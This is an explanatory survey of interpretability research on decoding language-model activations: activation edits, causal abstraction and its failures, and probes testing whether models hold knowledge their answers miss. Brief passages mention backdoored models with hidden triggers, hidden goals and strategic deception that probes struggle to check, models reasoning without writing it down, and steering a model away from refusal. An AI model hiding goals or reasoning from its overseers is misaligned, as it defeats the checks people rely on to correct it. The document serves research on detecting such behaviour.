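Some information may have no ready description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it. A description of a single activation also reveals little about the geometry of a representation or the steps of an algorithm. The 20% to 40% of variance that the autoencoders don't explain may contain such information, but it could also be detail that the model hardly uses.

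In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has become more concerned that models will do much of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.

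For now, it is best to treat a verbalizer's description as a lead that needs checking. For the Russian replies, the researchers could check it by looking for the faulty training data. Šekrst and Geld warn that such checks are hardest for hidden goals and strategic deception. Researchers know the hidden goal of a test model they deliberately misaligned, but they have no known answer to check against for a production model.

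## Whether changing activations can settle the choice

Researchers can check any readout, including a verbalizer's description, by editing the activation and seeing how the network's output changes. They hope this makes the choice of decoder unimportant. If changing a feature changes the output as expected from the feature's meaning, the network uses that feature, however the researcher found it.

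In the two-bit example, edits to the first layer can distinguish network A from network B, which no probe on that layer can do. Flipping either bit reverses B's output and flipping both leaves it unchanged, which is also how the product behaves. Nothing in A behaves this way, because A never combines the bits. Edits also show that network C doesn't use the product it computes, because flipping the product has no effect on the output.

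### Editing Othello-GPT's board

In the Othello-GPT experiments, Li and colleagues kept their nonlinear probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activation x until the probe reported a different board, B′:

x ← x − α × ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's output, L is its cross-entropy loss against the new board B′, and α is the step size. B′ differed from the real board in one square, where, for example, a white disc might become black. If the network uses the board to predict moves, its predictions should now be legal on B′.

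Editing a single layer was not enough, because later layers also read earlier positions, which the edit does not change. In one example, the next layer restored the original disc. Li and colleagues therefore made the edit in each of the last five layers.

If B′ allowed N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. On 1,000 positions that can occur in legal play, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On 1,000 positions that legal play cannot reach, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The network could not have memorised the right moves for the second group, because none of those positions occurred in its training.

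They also edited each square in turn and measured how much this lowered the probability of the network's chosen move. In the network trained on random legal games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense if strong moves depend on the whole board.

This is good evidence that Othello-GPT uses the board, but it does not settle how the network represents it. On any given turn, changing a disc from black to white also changes whether it belongs to the player about to move, so the same edit could work whether the network represents discs as "black or white" or as "mine or theirs". Li and colleagues made successful edits without finding the linear representation that Nanda and colleagues later found.

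### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a more general version of this test. A researcher proposes an algorithm with named intermediate steps, then checks whether editing the network has the same effects as editing the algorithm.

Suppose a network sees two pairs of objects and has to answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. Let b₁ be +1 if the objects in the first pair match and −1 if they differ, and define b₂ in the same way for the second pair. The correct answer is b₁b₂, where +1 means "yes" and −1 means "no". The proposed algorithm computes b₁ and b₂, then multiplies them.

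Now suppose one layer of the network stores u = b₁ + b₂ and v = b₁ − b₂. Neither unit is b₁ or b₂ by itself. To edit b₁ alone, we need an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites the activation in coordinates that correspond to the algorithm's steps:

φ(u, v) = ((u + v)/2, (u − v)/2) = (b₁, b₂)

An interchange intervention takes the value of one step from one input and inserts it into the run on another:

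1. Run the network on a base input in which both pairs match. The activation is (2, 0).
2. Run it on a source input in which neither pair matches. The activation is (−2, 0).
3. Apply φ to both, which gives (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). Replace the base's b₁ with the source's to get (−1, +1).
4. Apply the inverse of φ, which gives (0, −2), and let the network continue from there.

The same swap in the algorithm gives −1 × +1 = −1. The correct answer to both original inputs is +1, so the network would be unlikely to output −1 by accident. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such input pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

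Researchers usually don't know φ in advance. A method called distributed alignment search trains φ by gradient descent so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's. The researcher therefore has to choose a family of maps, much as someone training a probe has to choose a family of decoders.

### When the map does the work

Network D is based on an example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025). It solves the same task, but the layer we inspect stores b₁ and the finished answer y = b₁b₂, and the network outputs y. It has no unit for b₂ and no later step that multiplies b₁ by b₂.

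A small nonlinear map still makes D match the proposed algorithm perfectly. Because b₁ is always +1 or −1, b₁ × y = b₂, so we can set φ(b₁, y) = (b₁, b₁y). With the same base and source inputs as before, the swap again gives (−1, +1). The inverse map returns to D's own coordinates by multiplying these two numbers and writing the product, −1, into y. D then outputs the right answer using a product that the inverse map computed.

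No linear map can do this by swapping a single coordinate. When swaps between inputs with the same y change b₁ from −1 to +1, a linear map shifts y by the same amount each time. But some of these swaps must lower y from +1 to a negative value, and others must raise it from −1 to a positive value.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a far more general result. With no limit on the alignment maps, any network matches any algorithm for the task it solves, provided that:

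- there are only countably many possible inputs, as with text;
- different inputs give different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps, with a spare unit in each layer;
- the network solves the task correctly on every input.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. A layer can have only countably many activations, so φ can give each activation a code in which every coordinate is unique to it. Any one coordinate then identifies the whole activation, and so the value of every step so far.

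Swapping coordinates creates mixtures that no ordinary input produces. Each mixture still determines the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap. The proof can define the inverse map freely on these mixtures, so it sends each one to an unused activation from which the network outputs that answer. An unused activation is always available because there are uncountably many suitable activations and only countably many mixtures.

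The resulting map φ is effectively a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers, so passing the causal test with it is no evidence of which steps the network itself carries out.

### Matching algorithms to random networks

The theorem shows that a map exists but not that it can be trained, so Sutter and colleagues tried training linear maps and invertible neural networks of various sizes. On the matching-objects task, linear maps worked much less well at the third layer of a small trained network than at earlier layers. That drop would normally suggest where the network computes b₁ and b₂. With a nonlinear map, however, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer. The most complex map exceeded 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights.

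They also tested Pythia language models on sentences that introduce two people and then have one give something to the other. After "Kristi gave it to", for example, the model should name Juana if she is the other person. The proposed algorithm records the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose between them. Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on models with random weights. The maps could also align the algorithm, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

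The theorem does not cover these networks because it assumes that the network solves the task. But a random transformer almost surely gives different prompts different activations, and a powerful map can exploit those differences. The experiments suggest that the problem is worse in practice than the theorem alone implies.

The largest Pythia model in the study, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map was nearly perfect even before training started, and remained so throughout. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance, and came close to perfect only once training was complete.

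This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formalize this intuition. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

Researchers must therefore still choose which alignment maps to allow, much as they had to choose a decoder family. Allowing only linear maps can miss steps that the network stores nonlinearly, while allowing every map makes the test impossible to fail. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

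### Are linear maps safe?

One reply is to limit the complexity of the maps. We could do this with methods developed for probes, such as control tasks or description length, but these involve unresolved choices of their own. A simpler precaution is to train the same kind of map on a randomly initialised copy of the network. In the Pythia experiment, this would have shown that the most complex map's perfect score was no evidence that training had taught the model the algorithm.

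Linear maps may also be preferable for a theoretical reason. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that, for certain activation functions, minimal networks that solve the same sufficiently hard tasks are related by linear maps. But those maps connect one network to another, not a network to an algorithm, and real language models need not be minimal.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also produce false matches. Suppose an activation (g, n) stores a subject's gender as g and a number, n, that controls the verb. g is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", but no later layer uses it. The model writes "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both.

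The linear map φ(g, n) = (g, n − g) turns "man" into (−1, 0) and "woman" into (+1, −2). Putting the woman's first coordinate into the man's activation gives (+1, 0), and undoing the map gives g = +1 and n = +1, so the model writes "are". The opposite swap gives n = −3, so the model writes "is". For every pair with different genders, the edited model behaves as if feminine subjects took plural verbs, although gender has no effect on the verb in the unedited model.

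*Parasite Features* proves that an invertible linear map can create such a link whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions. The paper's experiments found a false link between gender and verb number in Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a free linear map on just two coordinates.

The same kind of map produced a more plausible false match in Llama 3.1 8B. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. The researchers looked for a "carry" feature in the model. Replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. They had found no such feature using rotations alone, but they found one using the slightly larger family of maps.

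However, removing the two-dimensional subspace that contained this feature and seemed to control carrying lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence against the match, but it isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

The geometry of the false features was another reason for caution. For real subject-verb agreement, inputs with singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions where the model produced the corresponding verbs. For the false features, one direction separated the inputs and a perpendicular one changed the output, so an edit had to move an activation to a place where inputs with its feature value would not normally lie.

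In an earlier dispute over a similar problem, Makelov and colleagues argued that some edits create an illusion by using directions that the network normally ignores. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can also overlap with those directions. In the examples from *Parasite Features*, the direction that separates the inputs may hold real information that the network uses for other tasks, so checking whether the network ever uses that direction would not be enough.

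### Testing whether the match generalises

Geiger and colleagues defend causal abstraction differently. They accept the theorem, and they accept that a network implements an algorithm even when the map is very complicated. Such a map in principle lets us control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every implementation gives a good explanation. A good explanation should help us predict what the network will do on untested inputs.

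They compare this to a child who is shown two shapes and two faces and can tell whether the two pairs have the same relation (both match or both differ). If the child does this by checking whether each pair matches and then comparing the answers, the same procedure should work when arrows replace the faces, as long as the child can tell up from down. If the child fails with the arrows, the original explanation was too broad.

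This test detects some bad maps. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low, so it did not represent a general procedure for choosing between two people.

Generalisation is the most convincing of these replies, because a lookup table cannot generalise to new inputs. But the result depends on which new inputs we try. The maps for random language models worked on new sentences with familiar names. The gender map in Pythia-1B also worked on held-out sentences, and a false link between two directions could generalise as widely as the directions themselves. We therefore have to combine generalisation with other checks, such as removing the feature and comparing the network with a random copy.

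Geiger and colleagues think linear maps may generalise better because they are closer to how networks work. They wrote in 2025 that no one had found a causal variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model. They also expect that the right restriction may vary between systems and tasks, so their defence gives us a reason to choose one family of maps over another, but it doesn't identify a family that suits every case.

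### Steering without a readable answer

Interventions can also succeed where decoders fail. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tested function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. The paper made each vector by averaging a model's activations over 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracting the average over 15 prompts without them. Adding the vector to the activation at the last token of a new prompt could, for example, make the model name a country's capital or give a word's plural.

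The paper covered 12 tasks and six models, or 72 pairs. Steering worked in 68 of them, counting any accuracy above 10% as success. The paper then applied the decoders to activations from prompts without steering. The logit lens could read the answer in 61 pairs, meaning the correct token was among its top ten more than 10% of the time in at least one layer. According to the paper, the tuned lens added one more pair and a small nonlinear probe another five, though one pair appears in both groups. In the remaining five, no decoder found the answer, although steering accuracy was between 46% and 90%.

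The table shows three pairs in which the nonlinear probe succeeded and the logit lens failed. The scores are percentages, and selectivity is in percentage points.

| Model and task | Steering accuracy | Logit lens, top ten | Nonlinear probe, top ten | Probe's selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, capitals | 88 | 6 | 40 | 27 |
| Llama instruct, first letters | 96 | 5 | 49 | 18 |
| Gemma instruct, first letters | 100 | 8 | 91 | 57 |

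In these cases, the logit lens alone would have been too strict. By contrast, the control task showed that the nonlinear probe's apparent success with object colours was a false positive. There are so few possible colours that a probe can list the most common ones every time, without using the activation, and still usually have the right one in its top ten.

However, the control did not show that the activations lacked the colours. The probe also scored so highly on shuffled labels that the test could hardly have detected a real signal. Three of the five pairs that no decoder could read involve object colours, so they are weak evidence that the information was missing. Another involves synonyms, a task with only 88 words. A fifth of those were held out for testing, so the probe may have had to name synonyms that never appeared among its training labels.

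Successful steering also doesn't show that the answer was there before the edit. Function vectors seem to work more like instructions than answers. In the base version of Llama, the best place to add the vector for capitals was the fourth of 32 layers, so the model still had many layers in which to look up the answer. Applying the unembedding to the vectors mostly gave meaningless tokens, even when steering was over 90% accurate.

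Sometimes steering itself made the answer readable. In the instruct version of Mistral, the logit lens found the right colour 1% of the time before steering and 92% afterwards. But in the base version of Llama, the lens's score for capitals never rose above 8% even after steering, although the model went on to name most of them correctly.

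## Experiments on whether models know more than they say

Researchers who claim that language models know more than they say are comparing two decoders. One is a probe on the model's activations. The other is based on what the model says, which researchers may define as the answer it writes, the probability it gives each possible answer, or its reply when asked whether an answer is true.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, trained linear classifiers on activations at the tokens of the answer itself. The classifiers detected errors better than existing methods, but generalised only between tasks that needed similar skills. A model can represent that it is guessing without representing the right answer, so detecting its errors doesn't show that it knows the right answer.

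### Ranking answers to the same question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define knowledge by comparing answers to a single question q. Let S(q, a) be any score for answer a that someone can compute from the model. The model's knowledge according to S is

K = share of pairs (a, a′) with S(q, a) > S(q, a′)

where a is a correct answer and a′ is a plausible incorrect one. A score is external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it can also use activations. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal score ranks more pairs correctly than every external score.

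Gekhman and colleagues tested three external scores: the probability that the model generates the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activations for the question and answer together. The study used 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, had a language model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was not in the sample.

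One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows some of the scores from Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct? | Generation probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
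| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

By this definition, the probe shows perfect knowledge, even though it gives both correct answers a probability below one half and would label them wrong if used as a yes-or-no classifier.

The probe ranked more pairs correctly than any external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its relative lead over the best external score averaged 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama, or 40% overall. (If the best external score ranked 50% of pairs correctly, a 40% lead would mean the probe ranked 70% correctly.) In a smaller test with 200 sampled answers per question, the lead for Qwen3-32B was 12.5%.

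For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 samples. Picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the correct answers missing from the samples would raise it to 32.0%.

To keep the probe from learning the tested facts during its own training, Gekhman and colleagues made sure that no subject or object appeared in both the training and test questions. Their positive training examples were the model's own top answers, so the probe might have learned to favour answers that the model is likely to give. But that would lower the scores of answers the model never gave, so it can't explain the 9%.

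The comparison with external scores is less secure. The definition requires the probe to beat every external score, but the experiment tested only three. The probe was trained on labelled examples and the external scores were not, so some of the probe's lead may come from the labels. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on the same examples but given only the model's output scores as input.

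P(True) was the best external score in every case, and Llama's gap would have been much larger without it. So some knowledge that seemed hidden when Llama had to produce an answer became visible when researchers asked it to check one.

### A model that always says yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied a more extreme gap. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The others each contained one change that made them invalid, such as an added negation or two swapped names. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50% and no decoder could recover validity from its written answers.

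A linear probe on layer 18 had an AUC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%, even though Villuri and colleagues always tested it on a form of argument that it had not seen in training. They then looked at the model's answer margin,

m(x) = u · h_L(x)

where h_L(x) is the last activation, after the model's usual rescaling step, and u is the unembedding's row for YES minus its row for NO. A model that has to choose between the two words says YES when m(x) is positive. The margin had an AUC of 0.887 without any training, so valid conclusions usually had higher margins than invalid ones. But every margin was positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

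Villuri and colleagues corrected this by subtracting a constant τ from the margin m(x) and counting the answer as YES only when the result was positive. This leaves the order of the margins, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. They fitted τ on 29 of the 30 forms of argument and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each form. With τ at about 2.93, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Setting τ to the median margin worked equally well and requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid.

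Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The average margin moved to 0.01 standard deviations above zero, the ranking of the conclusions stayed largely the same, and accuracy rose to 81.4%. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, higher than any cutoff on the original margin achieved, so the reasoning probably added some computation.

The size of the offset also explained most of the effect of rewording the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The margin's AUC varied much less than accuracy did. The 0.6B model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations before it was trained to please users, so that training was not the source of the offset.

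The table compares three sizes of Qwen3 on the 1,200 conclusions.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy of margin with fitted cutoff | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's written answers to the logic questions scored lower than the 4B model's, but 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, and the scoring counted those as wrong. Its margins ranked the conclusions as well as the 4B model's did. The probe's lead over the margin shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the largest.

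### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to diagnose a model whose answers are no better than chance:

- **Miscalibrated:** the margin has a high AUC, but the cutoff is in the wrong place. One fitted number repairs the answers, and nobody needs access to the activations.
- **Concealed:** the probe has a high AUC, but the margin's is near 0.5. The model has computed the answer in some layer, and the direction that separates YES from NO misses it.
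- **Absent:** both have a low AUC, so a linear probe finds nothing to recover.

The 0.6B model is mostly miscalibrated, and the probe's extra 0.076 is the concealed part. "Absent" is too strong a name for the last case, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a nonlinear form. "Undetected", which Villuri and colleagues use in their abstract, is more accurate.

One result falls outside these three cases. When the prompt replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with the options in one order, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. Moving the cutoff can't fix this, but reversing the two letters would give an AUC of 0.97. Villuri and colleagues think the model distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones but matched the letters to the wrong meanings. A probe trained on the output would hide the problem by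 learning the reversal.

Another weakness of the logic task is that an invalid conclusion can sound wrong by itself. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still had an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. For conclusions with an added negation, it reached 0.933 without premises. Much of the signal therefore did not depend on whether the conclusion followed from the premises. The premises mattered far more when the invalid conclusion used the same words in different roles, where the AUC was 0.592 without them and 0.915 with them.

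To remove such clues, Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it ended at a given position. Every false position was the true endpoint of some other path in the same group, so true and false positions had the same distribution. A probe given only the position had an AUC of 0.500, the value expected by chance.

The 0.6B model again answered YES to everything. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, both close to chance (0.5). This result serves as a control, showing that the probe doesn't automatically produce evidence of hidden knowledge. On paths of two or three moves, the margin's AUC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704.

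That last result fits poorly with the paper's main claim that most hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. On short paths, the margin missed more than half of the probe's AUC above the 0.5 expected from guessing. In the logic task, it missed only about a sixth. So concealment was the larger part of the gap in the cleaner of the two tasks, at least for this model. The 1.7B model looked more like a case of miscalibration. Its margin AUC was 0.799, and fitting the cutoff raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

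### Finding a fair comparison

Most earlier experiments let models write their answers freely, which gives a probe other clues to use. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusions and had two stronger language models mark them. They compared probes with a classifier that used only ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, its format and whether it looked complete. On the 4B model, this classifier reached an AUC of 0.947 under strict marking, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which can be detected from the text without probing the model.

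The labels were also a problem. When the researchers marked answers by checking for keywords, the probe scored 0.856 and the ten features scored 0.870. But this method accepted 15.7% of the answers, while the stricter judges accepted only 5.5%. A probe can predict keyword labels from anything in the activations that reflects the answer's wording, and this false signal remained when the researchers tested the probe on new kinds of argument.

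None of this shows that the activations contained no knowledge of the right conclusion, and it is weaker evidence against Gekhman's result than it may look. In that study the answers were short names, so a classifier that spots unfinished sentences would not help much. A misplaced cutoff can't explain the gap either. Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question, and subtracting a constant from both scores leaves their order unchanged:

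S(q, a) − τ > S(q, a′) − τ exactly when S(q, a) > S(q, a′)

Villuri's diagnosis therefore applies best to yes-or-no judgements. For factual recall, the open question is whether Gekhman and colleagues used good enough output scores.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used the average difference between activations for correct and incorrect answers as a direction for scoring new answers. In their tests, this direction picked out correct answers more often than the probability the model gave to each answer's text, which is only one way to measure what a model says.

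The probability a model assigns to an answer's text depends on the answer's length and how people usually phrase it, as well as on whether it is true. Researchers can avoid much of the effect of length and phrasing by showing the model all the options, each with a letter, and comparing its scores for the letters. If a model seems to know more than its scores on the answer text show, changing the question format may be enough to close the gap.

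Armstrong and colleagues found the largest gap on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used pairs of answers from this benchmark and reports AUCs of 0.80 to 0.97 for probes, but only 0.44 to 0.64 for methods based on the output. A large gap is plausible here because popular misconceptions are common in the text that models learn to predict. Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, which controls for topic and difficulty but not for wording. A probe could learn, for example, that true answers in the benchmark tend to sound more cautious. Training a classifier on surface features alone would be a useful check for this.

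### Whose knowledge a probe reads

Even a probe that predicts a model's mistakes may be detecting hard questions rather than anything particular to that model. To test this, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained two probes to predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly. One used Llama's own activations, and the other used the activations of a different model that had read the same question. They ran this test for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems.

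On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage in predicting its errors. Gemma's activations predicted its factual errors slightly better than other models' activations did. But Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' errors, so Gemma may just represent questions well.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that they were missing a real difference because the models agreed so often. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so if Gemma's activations predict whether Gemma will succeed, they also predict fairly well whether Llama will. They therefore trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong.

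On these questions, a model's own activations did slightly better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. When the researchers added the larger Qwen3-32B as another outside source, the three original models' lead averaged 0.015 to 0.034 AUC across layers, and seven of the nine results remained significant. The lead was near zero in early layers and became reliably positive from about the tenth to fifteenth layer, which would make sense if it reflected whether the model had found the fact in its memory. In mathematics, models had no such advantage, and another model's activations often predicted success better than the model's own.

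The size of the factual advantage is hard to interpret because the test handicaps the outside probe. If that probe has learned to detect signs that Gemma will succeed, it will wrongly predict that Llama succeeds on questions where only Gemma does. But this handicap exists only if Gemma's activations contain information about Gemma's own success. So the result is still evidence that activations contain information specific to a model, even if the gap overstates how much.

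*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan et al., 2026) found the same contrast between shared and individual knowledge in a much larger survey. It tested five models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and English. It sampled eight answers per question and counted a fact as known if at least 75% were correct and unknown if fewer than 25% were. For pairs of models from different families, 75% to 91% of the facts unknown to at least one model were unknown to both. The overlap for known facts was only 16% to 61%.

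Much of the overlap in unknown facts is unsurprising, since each model did not know at least two thirds of the facts in each language. This overlap was at most 1.6 times what chance would produce, while the overlap in known facts was 5 to 12 times chance. But the absolute figures matter more for predicting failures. When one model did not know a fact, a model from another family also did not know it 76% to 99% of the time.

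Aijaz and colleagues also trained linear probes to separate known from unknown facts before the model wrote anything. The probes reached AUCs of 0.89 to 0.95, while probes that used only the length of the question or the popularity of the topic scored at most 0.60. They conclude that there aren't many facts that models know but don't output, partly because 91% to 98% of the unknown facts never produced the right answer in any of the eight samples.

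This does not contradict the 9% that Gekhman and colleagues found, because the two groups define "know" differently. Gekhman and colleagues count a fact as known if the right answer ranks first based on the model's activations, even if the model never outputs it. Aijaz and colleagues label a fact unknown when the model fails to output it. Their probe is trained on those labels, so it predicts whether the model will produce the answer and can't show whether the model stores an answer it fails to produce. They accept that the model could fail because it hasn't stored the answer or because it can't retrieve it, and argue that the difference doesn't matter in practice.

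### Words that models cannot find

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, looked for retrieval failures without relying on a probe. They gave six models definitions of 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words and asked for each word. A model failed if it never gave an acceptable answer in 21 attempts, which happened for 15% to 29% of the English words.

Given a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times. When the researchers added that the word began with "u", it answered "unilateralism" in all 20 samples. Across all the English failures they analysed, giving the first letter produced the right word 61.6% of the time, compared with 11.2% in another set of attempts without the letter. With a wrong first letter, the rate was 4.8%. In Chinese, giving the first character raised the rate from 4.5% to 34.3%.

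The cue supplies part of the answer, so the models could partly be searching through words that begin with "u". Xia and colleagues also cued them with the first letters of made-up words and of real words that did not fit the definition. The models never produced the made-up English word in 1,600 cases. They sometimes produced the real but wrong word, though in English the right word came up two to three times as often. When a wrong word fitted the definition equally well, the models still favoured the right one in English, but this comparison used only 44 English words, and the models showed no such preference in Chinese.

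Xia and colleagues acknowledge that these results can't fully separate remembering from searching, but the results do show that 21 failures are poor evidence that a model lacks a word. This may not hold for other facts. On 300 questions that were not about vocabulary, first-letter cues recovered only 2.0% of the failures.

Xia and colleagues also compared ways of predicting whether a model would fail to name a word. A linear probe did better than chance, but two methods based on the model's output did better than the probe. One measured how much 20 sampled answers varied, and the other was P(True). The models' stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, was close to useless.

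The average failure rate of the other five models on the same word predicted a model's failure better than any of the probes did. In Chinese, even four simple features of a word's difficulty beat the probes. The probes may therefore just be recognising difficult words, so their success shouldn't be treated as evidence that a model represents its own ignorance. The activations may still add information, which conditional probing could test by using the other models' failure rates as the baseline.

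### Correctness and refusal

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, suggest another reason why probes for correctness may mislead. They argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether its answer is true. When a false answer follows from a misleading association in the training data, its activations largely overlap with those for correct answers, and standard detection methods fail. Activations for false answers with no such basis form a distinct cluster, which probes can detect. A probe could therefore do well on a test set full of wild guesses but miss confident errors based on misleading associations.

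In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) reasons that a model's decision to refuse a question should be easier to read than whether its answer is correct. The argument is that refusing is something the model does, so some layer has to determine it, whereas the truth of an answer depends on the world and the model need not represent it. Kazei tested this with 784 questions, some about well-known facts, some about obscure ones, and some about events after the models' training data ended. The study compared each probe with the best of several classifiers that were given only information about the question, such as its words, subject and expected difficulty.

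On Qwen3-1.7B, activations improved the prediction of correct answers by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the variation between test folds. The gain was 7.4 points for predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. On Gemma 2 2B, the gain for predicting refusals was 16.3 points.

Llama 3.2 3B's activations improved the prediction of correct answers by 24.9 and 21.3 points on two standard sets of trivia questions, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of Llama's gain remained when Kazei left out the refusals. Size does not seem to explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B did little better than the smaller Qwen on the one dataset where Kazei tested it. The difference may come from a stage of Llama's training that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, but no experiment has isolated the effect of that stage.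 So it would be a mistake to generalise from Qwen to language models as a whole.

Even Llama's large gain isn't evidence that it knows more than it says. Kazei's baselines used only the questions, not Llama's output probabilities, so those probabilities might contain the same information, as they did for Villuri's models.

Kazei also pushed Qwen's activations away from refusal on 30 questions it had refused to answer. With the strongest push, 77% of the replies were wrong answers and 17% were still refusals, so very few were correct. The refusals on these questions were therefore not hiding answers the model could otherwise have given. But all the questions concerned events after the model's training data ended, so it had probably never learned most of the answers.
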